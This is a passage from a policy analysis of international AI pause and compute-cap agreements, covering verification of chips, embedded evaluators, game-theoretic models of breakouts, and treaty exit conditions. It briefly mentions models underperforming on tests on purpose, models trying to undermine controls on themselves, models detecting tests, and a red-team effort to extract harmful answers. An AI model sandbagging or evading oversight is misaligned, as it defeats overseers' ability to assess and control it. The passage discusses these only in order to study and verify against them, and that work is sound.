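Current laws with compute thresholds impose duties on developers that exceed the threshold, but they do not cap training. Under the EU AI Act, developers of models above 10^25 FLOP have duties such as evaluation and incident reporting. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in 2025. California's governor vetoed a bill with the same initial threshold in 2024. The following year the state adopted a law that also uses 10^26 FLOP and requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes the usual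 pattern, in which a developer that exceeds the threshold has to assess the risks of its model.

Readers can easily confuse thresholds that trigger oversight with thresholds that ban training, because the numbers look alike. The European threshold is ten times as high as MIRI's ban, so the models that receive the closest scrutiny under EU law would be illegal under MIRI's agreement. Miotti and Wasil's treaty and MIRI's agreement each contain both kinds, with oversight starting at the lower thresholds and the ban at the upper ones.

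A mistake in a reporting threshold does less damage than one in a cap. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute as most useful as an initial measure for identifying models that need further evaluation. The developer of a harmless model that exceeds such a threshold does some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a cap would prevent anyone from building the model.

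The effects of a fixed reporting threshold and a fixed cap also change differently over time. In March 2025, the same recommendations described 10^26 FLOP as above the frontier, 10^25 as at the frontier and 10^24 as below it. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 since then. A fixed reporting threshold therefore covers more developers as runs grow, although it misses small models that better methods have made capable. A fixed cap allows more capable models each year as methods improve.

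### How a fixed cap erodes

The largest published estimate, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is 500 times MIRI's main limit. Suppose that methods improve by a factor g every year. After t years, a run at the limit produces what would take g^t times as much compute with today's methods. It matches today's largest run when g^t = 500, so

t = ln 500 ÷ ln g

| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until a run of 10^24 FLOP matches one of 5 × 10^26 today |
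|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 34 |
| 1.5 times | 15 |
| 3 times | 5.7 |
| 6 times | 3.5 |
| 60 times | 1.5 |

The last three rows show the range of current estimates. MIRI uses the threefold figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, but adds that more recent data appears to show a much faster trend. Other estimates are of about 6 or even 60 times a year. Part of the disagreement is probably about what to measure. Matching an existing model is easier than reaching a new level of capability, because followers can copy its methods and train on its output. Catching up matters here because a cap would leave many models above the limit in use.

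On the highest estimate, the cap might never restrain capability. Methods would improve 60-fold in one year and 3,600-fold in two, so the whole margin could disappear in the one to two years that MIRI allows for the agreement to take effect.

Research restrictions should slow these gains. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Those who continued in secret, without funding or publication, could not easily build on one another's work. Large experiments would need approval, and developers would have no new frontier models to generate training data or help with research. If the restrictions reduced the yearly improvement from 3 times to 1.5 times, the cap would last about 15 years instead of less than six. No government has tried such restrictions on AI, so nobody knows how large the effect would be. Some of the improvements behind the estimates may help large runs more than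 small ones, in which case the cap would last longer than the table shows.

Lowering the cap works only for a time, as with Yudkowsky's falling ceiling. To offset a threefold yearly improvement for 5.7 years, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to 2 × 10^21 FLOP. One H100 could perform that much computation in about two months, and the new limit would be below the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if methods kept improving. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

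### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

MIRI's agreement counts pre-training, reinforcement learning and any other process that adjusts a model's parameters as training. If a model was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit of 10^23 FLOP allows further training with only one five-thousandth of that compute.

But the limit applies to each post-training run, and Articles II and IV do not specify whether successive runs on the same model are counted together. A developer could carry out eleven runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each without approval and exceed 10^23 in total. Counting all training on a model since the agreement began would close this gap, but inspectors would then need a reliable history of each model.

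Run-time compute is harder to control because the agreement deliberately lets people keep using existing models, including with better tools or longer reasoning. The technical body would monitor the resulting capability gains, but a training limit does not prevent them.

Scher and colleagues accepted this because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that just running existing models could substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is less secure now that Anthropic reports that Claude writes most of the company's code. If a finished model can do much of the work of AI research, governments also have to control what people run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would require more invasive measures, which they give as a reason to act early. An agreement drafted with today's models in mind should probably limit the use of AI for restricted research from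 the beginning.

### Distributed training

Developers could try to avoid the cluster limit by spreading a training run over many small sites. Sixty sites with 16 H100s each have 960 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month if the connections between sites didn't slow training. If slow connections cut training to a quarter of that speed, the run would take about four months. The chips would cost around $30 million at 2025 prices, which is too much for hobbyists but not for a company or a government.

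MIRI's definition already counts these sites as one cluster, because it covers chips that share a building, chips connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, and chips that work together over any network. The run would therefore be illegal, but inspectors would still have to find it. The definition also limits the chips' total memory, which makes distributed training harder.

The ban on research into decentralised training is supposed to keep it inefficient, but the ban comes late, because researchers have already published methods that need less communication between sites. A drafter should assume that distributed training will improve somewhat and set the cluster limit low enough to allow for that.

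### The burden on ordinary users

Most people would notice little at first, because they could keep using existing chatbots and few individuals own 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers. At 40 per cent utilisation, a home computer would take about two and a half to eight years to reach 10^22 FLOP, so nobody would cross the threshold by accident.

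Miotti and Wasil's lower threshold, 10^21 FLOP, would affect more people. One H100 can perform that much computation in about a month, so a small company or an enthusiast who rents a single chip could come under regulations meant for dangerous AI.

Under MIRI's agreement, the burden falls mainly on medium-sized organisations. A university with 24 H100s would have to move them to a monitored facility or accept monitoring where they are. It would still own the chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A hospital or manufacturer that wanted to train a specialised model above 10^22 FLOP might have to give foreign officials access to its code and data. The agreement requires protections for confidential information and could make approval easier for safe applications, but some organisations would probably give up on training their own models.

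People would also lose the better models that companies would otherwise have released. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they believe the alternative carries a serious risk of extinction. Someone who considers that risk remote has little reason to accept the loss.

### Who may change the limit

Any compute threshold will become outdated, so the power to change it matters as much as the number chosen. Miotti and Wasil would give this power to a conference that meets at least once a year, and later to an international agency. Scholefield and colleagues would give it to the safety institutes, and they cite a suggestion that thresholds may need revision every couple of months. Over two months, the threefold yearly rate of improvement in methods amounts to a gain of about 20 per cent, and the sixtyfold rate to a doubling.

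In MIRI's agreement, the technical body proposes changes, and either the United States or China can veto them. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it. Scher and colleagues think that requiring both countries to agree protects the limits against short-term pressure to relax them.

The veto protects the two countries less well against erosion of the cap. When methods improve, an unchanged limit permits more capable models, so a country that wants a looser cap only has to veto every reduction. A drafter could reverse this by making the limit fall automatically every year unless both countries agree to suspend the reduction. The rate would be difficult to choose, because a schedule based on a wrong estimate of how fast methods improve would either allow dangerous models or ban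 harmless ones.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold in response to evidence instead of on a fixed schedule. Regulators would run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. MIRI's technical body could do something similar by testing the models that developers train with its approval. But those models would be limited to approved techniques, so the tests could miss progress researchers had made in secret.

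Giving the decision to two governments also means that every other member has to enforce limits it has no vote on. Scher and colleagues defend this on the practical grounds that the United States and China lead in AI and that two parties can agree faster than a hundred. Countries that joined could buy AI chips under supervision, while exporters would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. That may be a good exchange for a country with no frontier developers, but a country that hoped to build its own AI industry would be giving up that ambition under rules that only the United States and China could change.

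## Checking compliance and answering violations

Neither the United States nor China would keep to such rules for long without a way to check that the other was complying. Companies that agree to hold back together have the same problem. What inspectors have to look for depends on which of the four options the parties choose.

### What inspectors would have to see

Under a compute cap, inspectors need to know where the chips are and whether anyone is using them for a training run above the limit. They have to cover nearly every large cluster in every member state, because a forbidden run could take place on one they missed.

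A coordinated scaling pause requires checks in fewer places. If it begins on a fixed date, somebody has to check that a handful of known companies have no training runs in progress above the agreed size. If it begins with a trigger, inspectors have to confirm that each developer tested the model it is actually training, and that the model did not underperform on purpose. After a failed test, they must also confirm that the other developers received notice and stopped work on similar models.

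Anyone can check compliance with a slowdown that only sets an interval between public releases. Compute floors are much harder to check, because auditors have to find out what a company uses its chips for. Checking a limit on measured capability requires tests that companies cannot prepare for and access to unreleased models.

In a full pause, inspectors have to look for every kind of capability work, including some that takes few chips or none. But each finding is easy to judge, since any such work is a violation.

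How intrusive the checks are depends on how many sites and people inspectors have to reach and how many secrets they see there. On that basis, the options rank as follows, starting with the least intrusive:

| Option | Where inspectors have to look | What they have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated scaling pause | A few companies | Size of training runs; test results and notices |
| Compute cap | All large clusters in all member states | Number of chips and the kind of work they do |
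| Slowdown by compute shares or capability | A few companies, or more if several countries join | Purpose of everyday research, or unreleased models |
| Full pause | All clusters, and researchers without clusters | Code, experiments, data and uses of AI |

The middle of this ranking is debatable. A company would probably mind a slowdown more than a cap, but a government might prefer its own auditors in a few companies to foreign inspectors in every data centre. A cruder full pause, in which a government shut down its data centres, would also be easier to check, because inspectors would only have to confirm that the chips were off.

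### Finding and counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by two MIRI researchers, Scher and Thiergart (2024), is the most useful overview of verification methods. They assume that the likely violator is a well-funded, skilled government. In the simplest method, each country declares its chips, and foreign inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

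Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by sending it signals and timing the replies. A reply within 10 milliseconds would mean the chip was at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make a device elsewhere answer in its place.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. A violator can spread a training run over many small sites, but nearly all advanced chips come from a few factories, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would look for them through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence services and short-notice inspections.

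### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the owner can keep a register of what each one does. Inspectors check the register and work out whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

A low compute cap needs much more thorough checks than a high one. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s and the limit is 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's agreement. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, a chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours. The data centre has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of them to rule out a forbidden run. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, they would have to account for only about a fifth.

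Inspectors could check the register by rerunning a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both countries trust to keep that work secret. They could also attach a secure processor to each chip to save snapshots of its memory for comparison with the declared work. The processor's enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

Limiting the connections between chips requires no access to code. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its parameters, whereas chips that serve customers mostly send out text. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside, which would keep the groups from joining a training run on thousands of chips. This would work less well for MIRI's limit, because 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP on their own in about seven and a half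 months.

To check compliance with a capability limit or a triggered pause, countries may want to test each other's models. Part of a chip can act as a sealed environment that runs only code both sides have approved and reveals neither side's secrets. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the model being tested is the one the developer trains or uses. They would also need better tests than exist today.

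| Method | Readiness, according to Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|
| Declarations, counts and cameras | Usable at once if countries allow access |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Likely to work, with strong precedents |
| Limits on connections between chips | Minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access |
| Location reports from chips | Probably need chips that resist tampering better |
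| Secure processor beside each chip | One version could be ready to retrofit in under two years |
| Repeating declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Sealed tests of a rival's model | Simple versions soon, but perhaps not secure against a state |

Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to very soon, although most of the methods require years of development. Inspectors with physical access can often replace missing technology. In June 2026, Scher still listed checks on chip use among the methods that first need significant research.

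### Research that needs little compute

Checks on chips are least useful against research projects that need only a few chips. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on such research. He considers three kinds of violators: a government with a secret programme, a well-known company that generally obeys the law, and academics or others with few resources.

Scher favours automatic checks for known companies. An AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors wouldn't have to see trade secrets. The inspectors would need to be sure that the company had submitted everything and nobody had tricked the AI reviewer. They could also work at the company full-time, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A cheaper method is to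 have at least five employees from different divisions sign statements that no restricted research is taking place, but this would do little to stop someone determined to cheat.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be most effective against secret projects. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers from other countries might also need asylum for themselves and their families. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers further precedents: it lets inspectors interview staff and visit any site in a member state at short notice. No member has ever requested such a visit, so governments may not use even the strong powers a treaty gives them.

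Inspectors can also make secret discoveries harder to use. A team that finds a better method on a few hidden chips will probably want a large cluster to exploit it. Scher would therefore have inspectors review training on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. They could also test models for improvements that the declared work does not explain. Such tests can only justify a closer look, because researchers cannot predict capability well from compute and methods, and models can increasingly detect tests.

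A ban would deter many people even without perfect checks. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative.

AI systems that can do the research themselves would weaken that effect. A secret project currently needs both chips and rare experts, any of whom might talk. With capable enough AI, it would need only chips, and whistleblowing would become less useful because fewer people would know about the project. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem for this reason. He notes that inspectors would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring people. Software could scan everything that models read and write for signs of restricted research, but only on chips that inspectors know about.

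Governments could also try to prevent AI systems from becoming good at AI research. Scher gives the example of limiting code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and setting a maximum score on tests of AI research. Existing models would keep their abilities, so governments would also have to protect them from theft.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can allow some checks without a treaty. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to pacing, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, but the two companies have given evaluators very different access.

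Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover.

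Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of the company's risk reports but needs approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with a limited task:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the two plan a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring.
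- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks from early December.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

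Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides whether they may see more, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often the most relevant to pacing. But Transluce keeps editorial control, accepts no payment and will publish a record of the requests OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

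Apollo Research can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and several researchers say OpenAI has not provided it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thinks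 this claim may be true, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

Evaluators also need enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

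These arrangements could help check some kinds of pacing more than others. METR's team at Anthropic could probably check whether the company observes its 14-day wait. At OpenAI, none of the announced tasks includes measuring how much compute goes to capability research, so the assessors could not verify a compute floor. Each company also chose its own evaluators and could end the arrangement. A government that relied on these arrangements to enforce a rule would have to choose the evaluators itself and decide whether their work continues.

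### How long an agreement could hold

Inspectors have to find a violation while there is still time to respond. Gan models this problem as a game between two countries that have agreed to pause. As in his slowdown model, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. The leader therefore initially has 12 months to discover a breakout (a secret advance) and restart its own development.

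That time shrinks during the pause, even though both countries' capabilities stay the same. Their compute keeps growing, so a breakout that begins later makes faster progress.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks the pause without drawing a response gets 3.2, and one that waits while the other advances gets 0.6. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

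Monitoring can change this. Let m be the rate at which inspectors would detect a breakout, in findings per month, and w the number of months available for a response. The probability of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw), and a cheat who is caught gets only the 1.0 of a race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w

A country gains 2.2 from a successful breakout compared with a race, and 1.5 from a joint pause. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains, so m can be at most 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months.

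| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

Cooperation can last until month 18.9 of a planned 36-month pause. If monitoring costs half as much, it can last until month 31.8, but if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to them. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation can last only until month 10.9.

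The pause in Gan's example "holds" only in the sense that cheating is unprofitable on average. At the start, that takes only enough monitoring to catch 32 per cent of breakouts in time. Catching nine in ten would require monitoring six times as intense, which would cost more than three times what either country gains from the pause. Even when cooperation is possible, the game has another stable outcome in which both countries race because each expects the other to.

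### What the dates depend on

Gan's payoffs and cost of monitoring are illustrative, and he writes that there is no evidence on how much countries value survival and control. He also assumes the growth rate of compute, and that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. The follower's lag and catch-up time are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. The conclusion that growing compute shortens the response time is therefore much more reliable than any particular month in his results.

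The game also assumes that a follower wins decisively just by overtaking the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the top of the capability scale first. The breakout therefore fails if only finishing first matters.

An agreement is harder to sustain between countries that are nearly equal. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the agreement cannot begin at the original monitoring cost. If monitoring costs half as much, the critical time falls to about 3.5 months and the agreement can begin.

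If the countries are equally capable, one that breaks the agreement takes the lead immediately. How long cooperation can last then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. It can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead requires 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, but it can't begin if six months' worth is enough.

These results are a warning for the five-year pause in Plan A. But in Gan's model, the response time shrinks only if compute keeps growing, and Plan A would limit that growth. Checking chip factories may therefore be as important for a long pause as checking training runs.

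### Responding to a breach

In Gan's game, the only response to a breach is to resume development. This works if detecting the breach and restarting takes less time than the cheating follower needs to catch up. A one-year deadline for inspectors to find breaches would be adequate at first. But if a breach began in month 12 and inspectors found it ten months later, they would have met the deadline, and the follower would already have overtaken the leader. The deadline therefore has to get shorter as the pause goes on.

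Restarting also brings back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. A government that considers the race extremely dangerous may prefer to wait, and a cheat who expects this has little reason to fear a restart. When Gan replaces his mild illustrative risks with the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe in his main scenario, the leader's threat to restart isn't credible for the first 6.1 months. After that, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible, and cooperation is possible until month 10.4.

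MIRI's agreement adds responses that do not require anyone to race. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on AI chips and the materials and equipment for making them. If these fail, the coalition would directly disrupt the development of superintelligence.

Sanctions may take effect too slowly when a country has only six to 12 months to respond. Export controls do little about chips the violator already owns. Disruption could be fast enough, but an attack on a data centre in the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers. The threat of disruption is therefore more credible against a small country than against these two, whose compliance matters most.

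Gan's inspectors find either clear proof or nothing, but real ones will often find something ambiguous, such as a data centre with 2 per cent of its chip-hours unaccounted for. An agreement needs smaller steps for such cases, because otherwise governments would have to choose between ignoring a suspicion and ending the pause. The agreement could give the owner a few days to explain, then allow an inspection at short notice, and suspend chip deliveries if the host refuses.

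### Countries outside the agreement

A pause between two countries does not bind the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, half the AI Futures Project's estimate. If the United States and China paused together but let others continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

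They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and put pressure on those that refuse. They believe a determined coalition of the United States and China could bring nearly every country into the agreement and suppress dangerous development in the rest. This is plausible as long as advanced chips come from so few suppliers, but less so if better methods let a country reach the frontier with chips it already has.

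Outsiders also progress by copying. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months. Protecting models and methods against theft can therefore gain more time than a moderate restriction on chips. But Scher doubts that companies' security could withstand a well-equipped state.

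### Whether inspection endangers security

Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a country less secure. An inspector who reads training code can take a valuable method home, and an enemy can use a list of data centres to choose targets. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their agreement. Gan's cost of monitoring includes only resources, so a government that also fears spying would have less reason to join than his dates suggest.

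Leaks could also defeat the purpose of an inspection. If inspectors learn the leader's methods and pass them to the follower, the follower can catch up sooner, and the leader has less time to respond to a breach.

Some methods reduce this danger. A chip that reports its location need only reveal the general area, and an AI reviewer can report a violation without showing anyone the code. But most of the methods that protect secrets best still need years of development, while the ones available today depend on letting inspectors in. An agreement that begins soon would therefore require more trust in foreign inspectors than one that begins later.

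Scher warns that governments might also use the checks for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. The risk is obvious for software that monitors everything a researcher does at work and small for a protected whistleblower channel. This is another reason to prefer rules that inspectors can check by counting chips, and to restrict research only where a limit on compute would fail without it.

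## Deciding when a restriction ends

A restriction's exit condition is the date, finding or decision that relaxes or ends it. Two agreements can ban the same training runs and differ only in this clause, which makes one a pause and the other a permanent ban. Inspectors can confirm that a restriction is in force, but not that it has served its purpose, which depends on the exit condition.

The clause also affects who will sign. A government that expects large economic gains from AI wants to know when it can have them, while one that fears extinction wants to be sure the restriction won't end too early. After reading *Deconfusing Pauses*, a forum essay on moratoriums, one reader realised how strongly they opposed an indefinite moratorium. They thought it could last only if all science stopped or governments watched every person and computer, both of which they considered catastrophic. A moratorium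 with a credible end would meet much of this objection.

According to Finke, drafters have mostly worked on the restrictions and neglected how to end them. He uses "relaxation condition" for a condition for raising a compute limit and "termination condition" for one for ending the whole agreement.

### Six kinds of exit

| Exit | Who decides | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The drafters, in advance | The restriction ends |
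| Expert finding | A council of scientists | It continues |
| Measured safety progress | Whoever runs the agreed tests | It continues |
| Public consent | Voters or parliaments | It continues |
| Withdrawal by a party | One government | It continues |
| None | All parties together | It continues |

Only a restriction with a fixed end date ends automatically. Any other restriction ends only when someone decides to lift it, so people who want to keep it can often do so by delaying that decision.

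The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating conscious AI. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) points out that even with a fixed end date, somebody has to decide which discoveries would justify ending the ban early, extending it or changing its scope.

A treaty with no exit clause, such as the United Nations Charter, can still end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end it if they all agree, and one party can leave if circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. Finke finds such changes hard to predict, but thinks one likely case is an outside country gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the negotiators would almost certainly have discussed that danger, so a government could hardly claim later that it was unforeseen.

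### What older treaties provide

Finke surveys eight arms-control and environmental treaties or pairs of treaties, covering warships, nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and other subjects. None sets criteria for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its goal. Their rules on ending mainly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave. *Exiting Treaties*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, likewise describes withdrawal clauses as pervasive.

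Treaties vary widely in how they can end. The Biological Weapons Convention has unlimited duration, but a member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Washington Naval Treaty let any party end it for everyone with two years' notice after a minimum period, and Japan did so. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term that could be extended by up to five years. The parties extended it shortly before it would have expired. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now lapsed.

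An AI agreement that ends when its goal is met would therefore be unusual. That is a weak argument against it, because most of these treaties restrict things their members want to restrict indefinitely, whereas many supporters of a pause want to develop advanced AI eventually.

### Finke's four tests

Finke judges possible exit conditions by four tests:

- *Accuracy:* does the condition hold only when the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to meet it on paper or opponents try to block it?
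- *Verifiability:* can all parties see without dispute whether it holds?
- *Preservation of sovereignty:* can a government still leave if its view of AI changes?
- *Precedent:* has something similar worked in an earlier agreement?

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would care relatively more about the other three tests. His grades are qualitative judgements:

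| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
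| Conditions set later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only condition that gets a high grade for accuracy, but Finke concedes that nobody yet knows how best to measure it. In one of his examples, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When anyone could take part, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An agreement that relied on the first test would have loosened its limit too soon.

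The grades for an absence of incidents seem too high. Finke cites a count of 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, but it is often unclear whether the system, its user or its maker caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the restriction could also cause incidents on purpose. And a year without incidents from restricted models is weak evidence of what more capable ones would do.

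### Five years, then conditions

Finke proposes starting the restriction at once and writing the exit conditions later. The proposal is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first committed to research and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI is advancing too fast to postpone the limits, so Finke postpones the exit conditions instead.

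He recommends a five-year agreement. During that time the parties set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and they need the parties' approval. If the parties cannot agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country can withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

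This avoids guessing now what safety research will look like in five years, but it gives a lot of power to the least cautious party. The agreement ends after five years unless the parties extend it, so a government that wants to race can reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the parties could approve the conditions instead, but that only helps if the subset can also extend the agreement.

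Scher and colleagues choose the opposite default, an agreement of unlimited duration with a review conference every three years. Both the United States and China must consent to loosening it, so the more cautious of the two can keep the restriction in place for everyone. They think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that governments can always end a long halt early.

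### How much notice a country should give

Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing. He bases this on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, buys enough chips to train a model at the legal limit and starts building a data centre. A member that wants to stay ahead must be free to resume development by the time the data centre is ready. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in about four months, and Finke uses the shorter time.

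Four months is therefore the longest notice period that protects a member in this scenario, and only if the member discovers the project on the first day. If its intelligence services take six weeks to find the project, the data centre could be ready six weeks before the member is free of the restriction. The calculation also assumes that reaching the limit takes a whole frontier data centre. At MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a month-long run needs only about 1,000 H100 chips, which an outsider might install much faster in an existing building.

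The remaining members have the opposite interest, because a longer notice period gives them more time to respond. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements, in which 72 per cent had notice periods at least as long as his. A long period can also outlast the government that wants to leave. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would quit the Paris climate agreement, but the agreement's waiting periods delayed the exit until November 2020, and the country rejoined 107 days later.

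Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice and add a much harsher condition. A departing country must give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, and the others may still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence. This protects everyone else by letting a government leave the agreement but not resume frontier development. A government that wants a real way out will see little difference between these terms and having no withdrawal clause. Finke himself would omit the withdrawal clause if no one outside the agreement could realistically reach the frontier.

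### Conditions in real texts

The six-month period in the 2023 pause letter is easy to verify, has plenty of precedent, and requires governments to give up little sovereignty. But it is an inaccurate guide to when the restriction should end, because the date doesn't depend on what anyone has learned.

PauseAI's condition, "until we know how to build them safely", describes the right goal but doesn't specify who decides whether "we" know. PauseAI also requires that safety be guaranteed, which is stricter than its slogan, since engineers know how to build safe bridges without guaranteeing that none will collapse. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett doubts that developers could meet a demand for proof within decades, because a model might hide its intentions even from close examination. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would lift a halt once there is "justified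 confidence" that development will not cause catastrophe. That standard is more achievable than a guarantee, but two governments could easily disagree about whether they had met it.

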